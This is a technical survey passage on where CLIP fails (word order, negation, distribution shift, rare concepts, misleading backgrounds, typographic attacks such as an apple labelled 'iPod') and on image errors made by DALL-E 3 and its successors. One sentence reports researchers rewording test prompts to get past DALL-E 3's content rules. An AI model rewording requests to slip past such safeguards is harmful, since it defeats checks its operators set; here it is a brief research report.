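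A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model understands how a picture relates to its caption. CLIP's low scores are still informative, because it did badly even with both the picture and the odd wording to go on. The same trick doesn't work on Winoground, where each caption is correct for one of the two photographs. A model that always prefers the more natural caption gets a text score of zero.

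Hsieh and colleagues built their own test, SugarCrepe, by having ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions. For a photograph of a man swinging a tennis racket while a group watches, the false caption has the group swinging the racket while the man watches. The researchers removed any of these captions that turned out to be true, then chose a subset of 7,512 examples in which plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the answer. On this subset, the two text-only models fell to about 50%, the level of chance.

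| How the false caption differs | People | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of 17 versions of CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 100% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| One relation replaced | 97% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Two objects swapped | 99% | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| Two attributes swapped | 100% | 62.3% | 74.9% |

CLIP nearly matches people when the false caption names an object that isn't in the picture. It does much worse when both captions name the same objects. So the main finding from ARO holds up in a fairer test, although the score for swapped objects is based on only 246 examples and could easily be off by a few points.

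### Training on hard wrong captions

The obvious fix is to add reordered captions to the training batches. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP this way to make NegCLIP. For each true caption, a program added a false one with two of its parts swapped. It also added photographs similar to those already in the batch. This fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59% to 80% on ARO's relations test, and from 46% to 86% on identifying the correct word order in MS-COCO captions.

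These gains are less impressive in light of SugarCrepe. NegCLIP trained on false captions from a program, and programs also wrote the false captions in ARO. It could have learned to recognise awkward text instead of checking the caption against the picture. To separate the two, Hsieh and colleagues compared NegCLIP with a CLIP model fine-tuned on ordinary captions alone. When the false captions had two parts swapped, training on swapped captions gave these results:

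| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With swapped captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| False captions written by a program | 68.8% | 94.5% | 25.7 points |
| SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 5.4 points |

Most of the apparent improvement disappeared on the fairer test. The remaining 5.4 points suggest that the method does help a little.

Tests of negation are even easier to exploit. Hsieh and colleagues found that training on false captions containing "no" or "not" raised accuracy on similar captions from 61% to more than 99%. Only the false captions in that test had an added negation, so a model could score well by rejecting any caption with one. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason, while NegBench makes the negated caption correct in some questions and wrong in others. NegCLIP's training on word order did not help it on NegBench, where it scored 28.6% on MS-COCO photographs, compared with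 39.2% for the original CLIP.

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's handling of negation by training it on tens of millions of captions that mention absent objects. A language model wrote the captions, and an object detector checked that the objects were absent. Training on the full set, including multiple-choice examples, raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy from 39.2% to 54.4%, which still leaves nearly half the answers wrong. A version trained without the multiple-choice examples was better at searching, placing the right photograph in the top five for 57.8% of negated searches, up from 48.0%. However, fine-tuning on the same images with their ordinary captions raised this to 54.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from extra training in general.

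The language model LLaMA 3.1 helped write both the training captions and the test captions, so some of the improvement on the multiple-choice test could come from familiar wording, as it did for NegCLIP.

### Larger and newer encoders

Making the encoder larger has not solved the problem. The largest version of CLIP in SugarCrepe, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62.2% on swapped objects, about the same as OpenAI's smallest version. Alhamoud and colleagues compared image encoders with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found no improvement on negation. SigLIP did no better than CLIP, and neither did AIMV2, an image encoder from 2024.

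These results came out in January 2025, a month before SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 could do better than SigLIP because its training includes writing captions, which rewards attention to word order. Its higher ImageNet score is weak evidence that it does, because Hsieh and colleagues found that models with better ImageNet scores also tended to do better on SugarCrepe. But even the best models they tested scored far below people on swapped captions. Researchers were still working on negation in late 2026, when *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) appeared.

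### Does the comparison lose the information?

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue that CLIP's encoders do record which object is red, and that CLIP fails because the comparison between image and caption can't use this information in the form in which it's recorded.

They used computer-generated scenes, many with two simple objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. When CLIP had to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right between 50% and 56% of the time. They then tested each encoder separately, leaving CLIP unchanged. For each kind of object, they trained a small linear classifier to predict its colour from the embedding. With eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings. The test scenes used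 combinations of colour and object that the classifiers had not seen in training.

Comparing these scores with random guessing (12%) makes them look stronger than they are. A classifier given only the fact that a scene contained something red and something blue could get the cube's colour right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues ran a better control by training encoders to record which colours were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's encoders do better than this, so they hold some binding information, but for text the margin is only 15 points. The binding information in the image embeddings also weakens as scenes get more crowded, with accuracy falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

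Their second experiment is more convincing. They kept both encoders fixed and multiplied each text embedding by a single matrix, $A$, before comparing it with the image:

$$\text{score} = z_i \cdot (A\, z_t)$$

They trained the matrix on true and swapped captions. In one set of scenes, accuracy on unfamiliar examples rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix can only recombine the numbers that the text encoder has already produced, so those numbers must have contained the information needed to tell the captions apart. The repair also takes little computation, since a company with millions of stored image embeddings wouldn't have to recalculate them.

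The matrix helped much less on real photographs. CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74% when the matrix was trained on MS-COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's photographs, and to 68% when it was trained on a different dataset. People score about 99%. So the explanation works well for coloured shapes but only partly for ordinary scenes. Koishigarina and colleagues limit their claim to attribute binding and do not extend it to negation.

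### Can one similarity score be enough?

Kang and colleagues argue that better training cannot remove the fault, because it lies in the geometry of CLIP's embeddings. CLIP compares one embedding per image with one per caption by cosine similarity. As long as it does so, they say, no arrangement of the embeddings can represent the basic content of images and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation correctly.

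Their proof begins with a reasonable requirement. A picture of objects $x$ and $y$ should match the text for $x$ better than the text for some absent object $z$:

$$p_{xy}\cdot c_x > p_{xy}\cdot c_z$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the embedding of the picture, and $c_x$ and $c_z$ are the embeddings of the two texts, all scaled to length 1. From this, Kang and colleagues conclude that the embedding of a picture with two objects must be a combination of the embeddings of the separate objects, added together. It is easy to see why addition would be a problem for binding. If colours also add, then

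$$(\text{red} + \text{cube}) + (\text{blue} + \text{sphere}) = (\text{blue} + \text{cube}) + (\text{red} + \text{sphere})$$

and the two scenes have the same embedding.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the requirement to the sum. The requirement is an inequality that many embeddings can satisfy, but Kang and colleagues replace it with a search for the single best embedding, the one closest to the objects present and furthest from all others. They also assume that the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together. An embedding slightly away from the best position could still meet the original requirement while leaving room to encode which attributes belong to which object.

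A small example shows how one cosine similarity can reflect both content and binding. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents the shared content of the two scenes, the second the pairing of colours and shapes, and the third some unrelated subject. The picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and its true caption are both (4, 1, 0). The caption with the colours swapped is (4, −1, 0), and a caption about a harbour is (0, 0, 1). The picture's cosine similarity is 1 with the true caption, 15/17 or about 0.88 with the swapped one, and 0 with the harbour caption, so the three are ranked correctly. The example doesn't cover every condition that Kang and colleagues set.

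Koishigarina and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP on two-object scenes, it chose the true caption over the swapped one every time in the test. In one dataset, it ranked the true caption first among all the captions 97% of the time. It still used one embedding per image and one per caption. Those scenes contain few kinds of object, so the geometry could be more limiting in the real world.

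Some of Kang and colleagues' conditions for negation are stricter than most users need. They require "no dog" to be less similar to "dog" than to any other text, even "submarine". A search engine only has to rank pictures without dogs above pictures with them. Still, "no dog" is hard to place in CLIP's embedding space, because it has to match pictures of kitchens, harbours and almost everything else without a dog.

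Kang and colleagues propose keeping more of the encoders' output. They compare every word or word fragment in the caption with every patch of the image, and a small network turns the grid of similarities into one score. They report consistent gains over CLIP-like models on several tests. This fits with Koishigarina and colleagues' main finding, because in both cases the encoders' output contains information that CLIP's usual score doesn't use. The impossibility claim looks too strong, at least for attribute binding. The more likely explanation is that CLIP's training does little to favor an arrangement that preserves binding.

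### Comparison with language-only models

Most large language models learn by predicting the next word, which makes word order hard to ignore. After "the horse is eating the", a noun such as "grass" is likely. A model given the preceding words without their order couldn't determine whether a noun, a verb or "the" should come next, so its predictions would be worse throughout the text.

The text-only models in Hsieh and colleagues' study did reject the idea that grass eats horses. Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP's text encoder with a Sentence Transformer, which is trained only on text and turns each sentence into one embedding. CLIP gave captions such as "a dog" and "no dog" overlapping embeddings, while the Sentence Transformer separated them clearly, both by object and by negation. So an encoder can represent negation in a single embedding if its training requires it.

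However, training a model on text doesn't guarantee that it will be sensitive to word order or negation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite studies of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Those studies found that shuffling the words in BERT's training sentences hardly reduced its performance on later tasks, and that it was insensitive to negation. Alhamoud and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which larger language models also had trouble with negation, though they consider the problem more severe in CLIP. These studies are too old to show how well the language models of 2026 handle word order or negation.

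Combining a language model with an image encoder doesn't remove the difficulty with negation either. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images. The models did much worse when the question contained a negation. Among these models, performance fell as size increased, then began to improve only in the largest.

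## When does CLIP fail to recognise what is in an image?

CLIP often fails on image styles that were rare in its training data and on things that seldom appear online. Text in an image can cause CLIP to misclassify it, and an unusual background can lower accuracy. CLIP still classifies unfamiliar photographs much more accurately than earlier image classifiers did. Researchers disagreed for several years about why, and their answers help predict where CLIP will fail.

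### How researchers measure robustness

Researchers test how well image classifiers handle distribution shift, or data unlike their training data, with test sets that show ImageNet's categories in other ways, such as sketches or objects photographed from odd angles. Radford and colleagues report that ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, made five times as many mistakes on seven of these sets as on ImageNet's own test photographs.

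Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too, so a higher score there may only reflect a better model in general. Effective robustness corrects for this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it for a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

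Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted set. The function $\beta$ gives the typical shifted-set accuracy of ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score. Suppose ImageNet-trained models that score 70% on ImageNet usually score 30% on a set of sketches. A model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on the sketches then has an effective robustness of 15 points.

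### Zero-shot CLIP and the cost of adapting it

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. A 75% reduction would shrink a 36-point gap to 9 points.

Some of this gain came from CLIP's flexible category names. One of the shifted sets has the category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers testing an ImageNet classifier on it had to count the answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing captions to suit each test set raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

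CLIP lost much of its robustness when OpenAI adapted it to ImageNet by training a classifier on its embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the datasets with distribution shift fell slightly.

| Shifted test set | What it contains | Change after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in much the same way as ImageNet's | Clear gain |
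| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | −4.7 points |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | −2.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | −1.9 points |
| YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid | Frames from videos | No significant change |

Training a classifier on ImageNet with CLIP's features clearly improved accuracy on only one of the other test sets, the one that most resembles ImageNet. This suggests that the classifier learned patterns specific to ImageNet's photographs, though Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation. Classifiers trained on only a few examples per category kept some of CLIP's extra robustness, but less than zero-shot CLIP with the same ImageNet accuracy. A developer who adapts CLIP to one collection of photographs should therefore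 also test it on pictures from elsewhere, because accuracy can rise on the original collection while falling on other pictures.

Radford and colleagues wondered whether language models such as GPT would be as robust as CLIP when used zero-shot. They cite a 2020 study of question-answering models that found little sign of improved effective robustness, but that study predates today's language models.

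### Handwritten digits and other unfamiliar material

CLIP is surprisingly poor at recognising handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP correctly identified 88% of the digits in MNIST, a dataset that beginners in machine learning often use. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, does better when trained directly on the pixels.

CLIP did well on digitally printed text, which is common online, but poorly on MNIST's handwritten digits. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation. It avoids the problem when the training data are varied enough to include something like the test images, and they call it naive to assume that the data will always be that varied.

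The comparison with logistic regression is a little unfair to CLIP, because that classifier was trained on labelled MNIST digits and CLIP was not. But people who can read printed numbers can usually read handwritten ones without training.

CLIP can also fail on ordinary pictures when the question is unusual. Its accuracy was close to random when judging the distance to the nearest car. Online captions often describe cars but seldom give their distance.

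### Which part of the method made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- **The number of images.** Earlier studies had found that training on a smaller random sample of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Language during training.** Models trained on captions were no more robust than models trained on category labels for the same images.
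- **Language during testing.** More than a hundred combinations of caption templates and category names, some padded with random words, produced no real gain.
- **The contrastive loss.** Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet's pictures, had little or no effective robustness.
- **The mix of images.** Changing this did make a large difference.

To test the effect of language during training, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and labels, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs and their text, using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the photographs and their labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as a typical ImageNet model. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

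Researchers also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without language training. They trained an image encoder on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, using only the images. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category, which they used as the label and found with a simple text search. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on the same 15 million photographs with their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

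Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use a huge range of images without labelling them. The experiments support this well, but they used much weaker models than OpenAI's. The caption-trained model in the first comparison scored 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the best CLIP, and the researchers could not train any models on OpenAI's private dataset.

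### Were the test pictures already in the training data?

Training on 400 million varied images might help CLIP learn general features that work in new situations, or it might improve test results simply because some of the images resemble those in the tests.

OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Removing the copies from the tests rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the most that copies raised accuracy on any dataset was 0.6 points. But training on similar images that aren't copies, such as a sketch of a different dog in the same style, could still improve CLIP's test results.

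*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined test images that closely resemble training images, as well as those that duplicate them. A CLIP model trained on LAION, the public dataset behind OpenCLIP, recognised 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

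They then removed the advantage. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar still. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest and compared it with one trained on the full set:

- accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%
- an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%.

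The CLIP model kept an effective robustness of about 31 points when it was trained without the images most similar to the test images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that this similarity could not be the main explanation for its robustness.

A year later, members of the same group challenged that conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting near matches leaves many other drawings in the training data. Even after a similar deletion covering six test sets together, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were sketches, paintings or other renditions. The model had therefore trained on millions of drawings of other things, even if it had never trained on a sketch closely resembling the test dog.

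For a stricter test, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. They kept only images classified with high confidence, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models on equally large sets with different mixtures of the two. The accuracies below are averages over several test sets, after images of the wrong type were removed.

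| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained no drawings. On difficult photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, this photograph-only model was as robust, relative to its ImageNet accuracy, as a model trained on the full mixture. Training on varied photographs is therefore enough for CLIP to handle new photographs, but it needs examples of drawings to do well on drawings. Its poor result on handwritten digits fits this pattern.

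These models were small, and OpenAI trained CLIP on about seven times as many images. However, the relative loss was much the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. The photograph-only model still recognised some drawings, and adding relatively few renditions to a large set of photographs worked well. A developer who needs CLIP to handle technical drawings, for example, would probably gain more from collecting some of those drawings than from adding many more photographs.

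### Rare concepts

Even among ordinary photographs, CLIP recognises some things much better than others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) linked these differences to how often each thing appears in the training data. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks and searched for them in five public training datasets. They counted a training example only if a text search found the concept in its caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

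Across CLIP models of different sizes and training sets, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples. For a concept with $n$ examples, the relationship is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points.

**Example – A rare bird and a common one**

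Suppose each tenfold increase adds 8 points, and CLIP recognises a bird with 100 training examples half the time. Reaching 58% takes 1,000 examples, 66% takes 10,000 and 74% takes 100,000. The first 8 points cost 900 extra pictures and the last 8 cost 90,000. (The figures are invented.)

This matters because more than two-thirds of the concepts in the study made up a negligible share of the training data. The same concepts tended to be rare in all the datasets, which suggests that the shortage comes from the web itself. Meta's method of limiting common concepts, described earlier, gives rare ones a larger share of training, but it can't add pictures that aren't on the web.

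Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

The word "determines" in the paper's title is a little strong for a correlation between concept frequency and performance. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise in themselves. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, and telling them apart might be difficult even with plenty of pictures. But the link is more convincing because the trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests. It also appeared in models trained only on computer-generated images and captions, where the mix of concepts was quite different.

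People need far fewer examples than CLIP does. Radford and colleagues asked five people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs. The participants averaged 54% with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5%, but it was trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one image a second.

Language-only models have a similar weakness. Udandarao and colleagues relate their finding to earlier studies of language models, including one by Kandpal and colleagues that linked accuracy in question answering to how often the relevant information occurs in the training text. CLIP has a further difficulty, because a picture is useful to it only if the caption fits. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the picture and the caption in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A photograph of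 a kingbird captioned "Saturday morning walk", for example, does little to teach CLIP the bird's name.

### Misleading backgrounds

A classifier can learn to recognise polar bears partly by the snow around them. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, because it holds in most of the training pictures but isn't part of what makes an animal a polar bear. CLIP's training doesn't discourage this, because using the snow lowers the loss if it helps to match a photograph with the caption "a polar bear".

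Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP on CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app where people share wildlife sightings. One part of the dataset shows the animals in their usual surroundings and the other shows them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass (*SwordBench*, 2026). All the animals belong to ImageNet categories, so the researchers could compare CLIP with ImageNet classifiers.

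Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different designs and training data all did noticeably worse on images with unusual backgrounds. The same backgrounds had only a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers, although CLIP is usually the more robust of the two.

The choice of test pictures explains part of the reversal. The dataset's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, notes that researchers mostly designed the earlier robustness tests around ImageNet models. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because it consists of pictures that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. CounterAnimal has the opposite bias because its creators used a CLIP model's accuracy to decide which backgrounds to include. Each test is harder for the kind of model used in selecting its pictures, so neither can show which kind is more robust overall.

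Later studies also suggest that the background does not cause the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it, but for two of the stronger CLIP models the gaps hardly changed, staying at around 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) hid different regions of each picture to find out which ones affected CLIP's answer. It attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may also be further from the camera or partly turned away.

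CLIP loses accuracy on the CounterAnimal photographs, but the loss is an unreliable measure of how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better training data reduced the loss.

### Words that override the picture

A typographic attack changes how a model classifies an image by placing written words in it. In the best-known example, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when it had a paper label reading "iPod". The attacker needs only a pen and paper, with no access to the model.

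The attack is possible because some units in CLIP's image encoder, which researchers call multimodal neurons, respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This helps CLIP match images to captions, since the caption for a photograph of a shop sign often includes the shop's name. But because the word "iPod" and a picture of an iPod have similar embeddings, CLIP can't reliably tell them apart.

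**Example – The labelled apple**

Suppose an apple has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 with "a photo of an iPod". With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the apple caption gets a probability of more than 99.9%. A label reading "iPod" changes the similarities to 0.27 and 0.30. CLIP now gives "iPod" a probability of 95%, although the apple is still in full view and its own score has hardly changed. (The similarities are invented.)

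In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) traced CLIP's tendency to focus on written words to captions that repeat text visible in the image. Book covers, posters and advertisements often have such captions. The researchers ran a text-reading program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION and found text in 55% of them. In about a third of all the images, at least one word also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the matching image, or 30% allowing for small misreadings by the program.

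When an image contains words from its caption, a model can match the two by reading alone. To find out whether CLIP did this, Lin and colleagues digitally painted over the words in LAION's images and measured how well OpenAI's CLIP still matched the images with their captions. As a control, they painted over areas of the same shapes taken from other images.

| Image | Average similarity with its caption |
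|---|---|
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Contains text, other areas painted over | 0.326 |
| Contains text, all text painted over | 0.297 |

The difference between the last two rows, about 0.029, is an estimate of how much the words themselves contributed. With a multiplier of 100, this small difference changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about 17. However, some images scored higher without their text.

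Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION. Those trained on captions that repeat the text in the image learned to spot words well but lost most of their ability on other zero-shot tasks. They therefore argue that these captions, rather than an ability that emerges with scale, explain why CLIP can read. Their argument is convincing for models trained on LAION, but applying it to OpenAI's CLIP is an inference because that model's training data are private.

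Using OpenAI's CLIP to select LAION's image-caption pairs may have made the problem worse, because CLIP tends to give high scores to pictures containing text that matches their captions. Lin and colleagues showed OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, which was trained on the filtered data, words printed on blank backgrounds, and found that OpenCLIP had the stronger bias towards text.

The weakness was still present in 2025. *From What to How* (2025) searched several sizes of CLIP for internal features that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident answers. Checking these by hand turned up more than 220 failures of four kinds:

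- words with two meanings, such as "crane"
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- writing in the image
- misleading visual associations.

CLIP resisted misleading visual associations better than the simple linear classifiers in the comparison, which is further reason for caution about CounterAnimal. It was significantly worse than the classifiers at handling ambiguous names and writing in images. A classifier trained on labelled photographs has no text encoder, and reading text would rarely help it in training, so it treats the word "iPod" on an apple like any other mark.

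Larger models did better in the same study, and more detailed captions helped, especially when the image contained writing. Developers can also change the model or its training data. Lin and colleagues cite one method that trains an extra layer to separate CLIP's reading of text from its other visual information, and several that remove text-heavy pairs from the training set. Any of these changes could make CLIP less useful to the many people who want it to read text. For example, a search for photographs of a particular shop may depend on the sign above its door.

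CLIP misidentifies the labelled apple because it gives more weight to the word than to the visible fruit. Language-only models have no direct counterpart to this failure because they receive only text. A false sentence in their input can still mislead them, and they share CLIP's difficulty with ambiguous words like "crane".

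## What do DALL-E 3 and its successors get wrong in the images they make?

DALL-E 3 often put objects in the wrong place, misspelled words and drew the wrong species of plant or bird. It also had trouble with exact numbers of objects, with prompts that ruled something out, and with giving each object its own colour or shape. The best image generators of late 2026 rarely get a single object or its colour wrong, but they still make mistakes with counting, spatial relations and negation, especially when a prompt has several requirements.

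### Errors that OpenAI explained

Betker and colleagues warned that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". They attributed this to the captioner, the model that wrote most of the training captions, because it was also unreliable at describing where objects were. Their examples of common failures include prompts for a park with a golden retriever on the left and a tabby cat on the right, and for a horse riding an astronaut.

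**Example – Left and right in the training captions**

Suppose a captioner names the correct side in 70% of the captions that mention left or right, and the wrong side in the other 30%. A generator that learned this pattern perfectly would put the dog on the correct side 70% of the time. More captions of the same kind would not improve it. (The figures are invented.)

The captioner is probably not the only cause. Stable Diffusion XL, from the same year, did not use OpenAI's captioner, yet *DraCo* (2025) reports that it scored only 0.15 out of 1 for position on GenEval, a common test of image generators. Generators also learn little about position from web captions, which seldom mention it.

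DALL-E 3 could write words in a picture because OpenAI had taken care to have the captioner copy out prominent text, but the words often had missing or extra letters. Betker and colleagues suspected the T5 text encoder, which receives tokens rather than letters, and suggested trying an encoder that works with characters. T5 may receive a word such as "bakery" as a single token, in effect an entry number in a vocabulary, which doesn't show that the word begins with "b" or has six letters. The generator therefore has to learn the spelling from pictures that contain the word. Tokens probably make spelling harder to learn but not impossible, since most language models also use tokens and spell ordinary words well.

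The captioner also invented names. For botanical drawings, it often made up a genus and species, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. For birds, it either made up the species or left it out. A wrong name in a training caption links the picture of one plant to the name of another, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with prompts such as "Arum dioscoridis", a flowering plant.

OpenAI stated its explanations for the errors in position and species as fact, and its explanation for the errors in lettering as a suspicion. It did not report an experiment testing any of these explanations, such as retraining the generator on corrected captions.

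### What independent tests of DALL-E 3 found

DALL-E 2 was very poor at depicting relations between objects. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested it on 15 basic relations, and people judged that only about 22% of the images matched their prompts.

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 on the same 75 prompts, a third of them slightly reworded to get past its content rules. The researchers told the system not to rewrite the prompts and repeated each request until the final prompt matched their own, so the results reflect the image generator without GPT-4's help. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", more than 80% of judges on average agreed that a DALL-E 3 image matched its prompt, compared with less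 than 40% for DALL-E 2.

The results were worse when Fu and colleagues swapped the two objects, turning "a tiger chasing a rabbit" into "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell sharply for "chasing", "on" and "in", but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where the swap leaves the meaning the same. DALL-E 3 therefore seems to have relied partly on how things usually appear together. As a check, the researchers used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt's wording was. More likely prompts produced better matches, but the correlation was only 0.09, so familiar wording explains very little of the difference between images.

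Prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", were also difficult. Most combinations of relations got low agreement.

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) were more critical in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*. They asked 178 people to judge DALL-E 3's images for prompts about relations ("a potato under a spoon"), negations ("something that is NOT a potato") and numbers ("6 potatoes"). None of these kinds of prompt reliably got more than 50% agreement, and negations and numbers above three did worst. The prompts probably explain part of the disagreement with Fu and colleagues about relations, since a potato under a spoon is less familiar than a box on a table.

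Image generators in general were poor at counting at the time. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* found that even the most advanced ones could produce an exact number of objects only when the number was small, and that accuracy fell quickly with each additional object. They also handled "few", "as many as" and zero poorly.

### How automatic tests score a picture

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most tests use other models to check the pictures. GenEval, from 2023, has 553 prompts that ask for one object, two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, a position, or two objects with a colour each. A model called an object detector finds the objects in the picture and draws a box around each one. A program then counts the boxes or compares their coordinates, and CLIP identifies the colours.

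Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator of the same generation as DALL-E 3, scored 0.98 for single objects and 0.85 for colours, but only 0.39 for counting, 0.23 for giving each of two objects the right colour and 0.15 for position. It could usually draw a purple object, but often failed when one object had to be purple and the other green.

T2I-CompBench, another test from 2023, also uses a detector for positions and numbers. For colours, shapes and textures, it uses a model that answers questions about pictures (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*, 2024). DALL-E 3's published scores for colour, shape and texture binding came from this part of the test. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the test to 8,000 prompts and tested 11 generators, including DALL-E 3.

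Many newer tests score an image only by putting questions about it to a vision model. In TIFA, a language model splits the prompt into questions, such as "Is there a cow?" and "Is it made of plastic?", and the score is the share that the vision model answers as expected. In VQAScore, the single question is whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the vision model gives to "Yes".

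### Why GenEval is worn out

For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments to check GenEval's automatic scores. When GenEval came out, its scores agreed with human judgments on 83% of images. By 2025, its scores were far too low for the best models.

| Generator | Automatic GenEval score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
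| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

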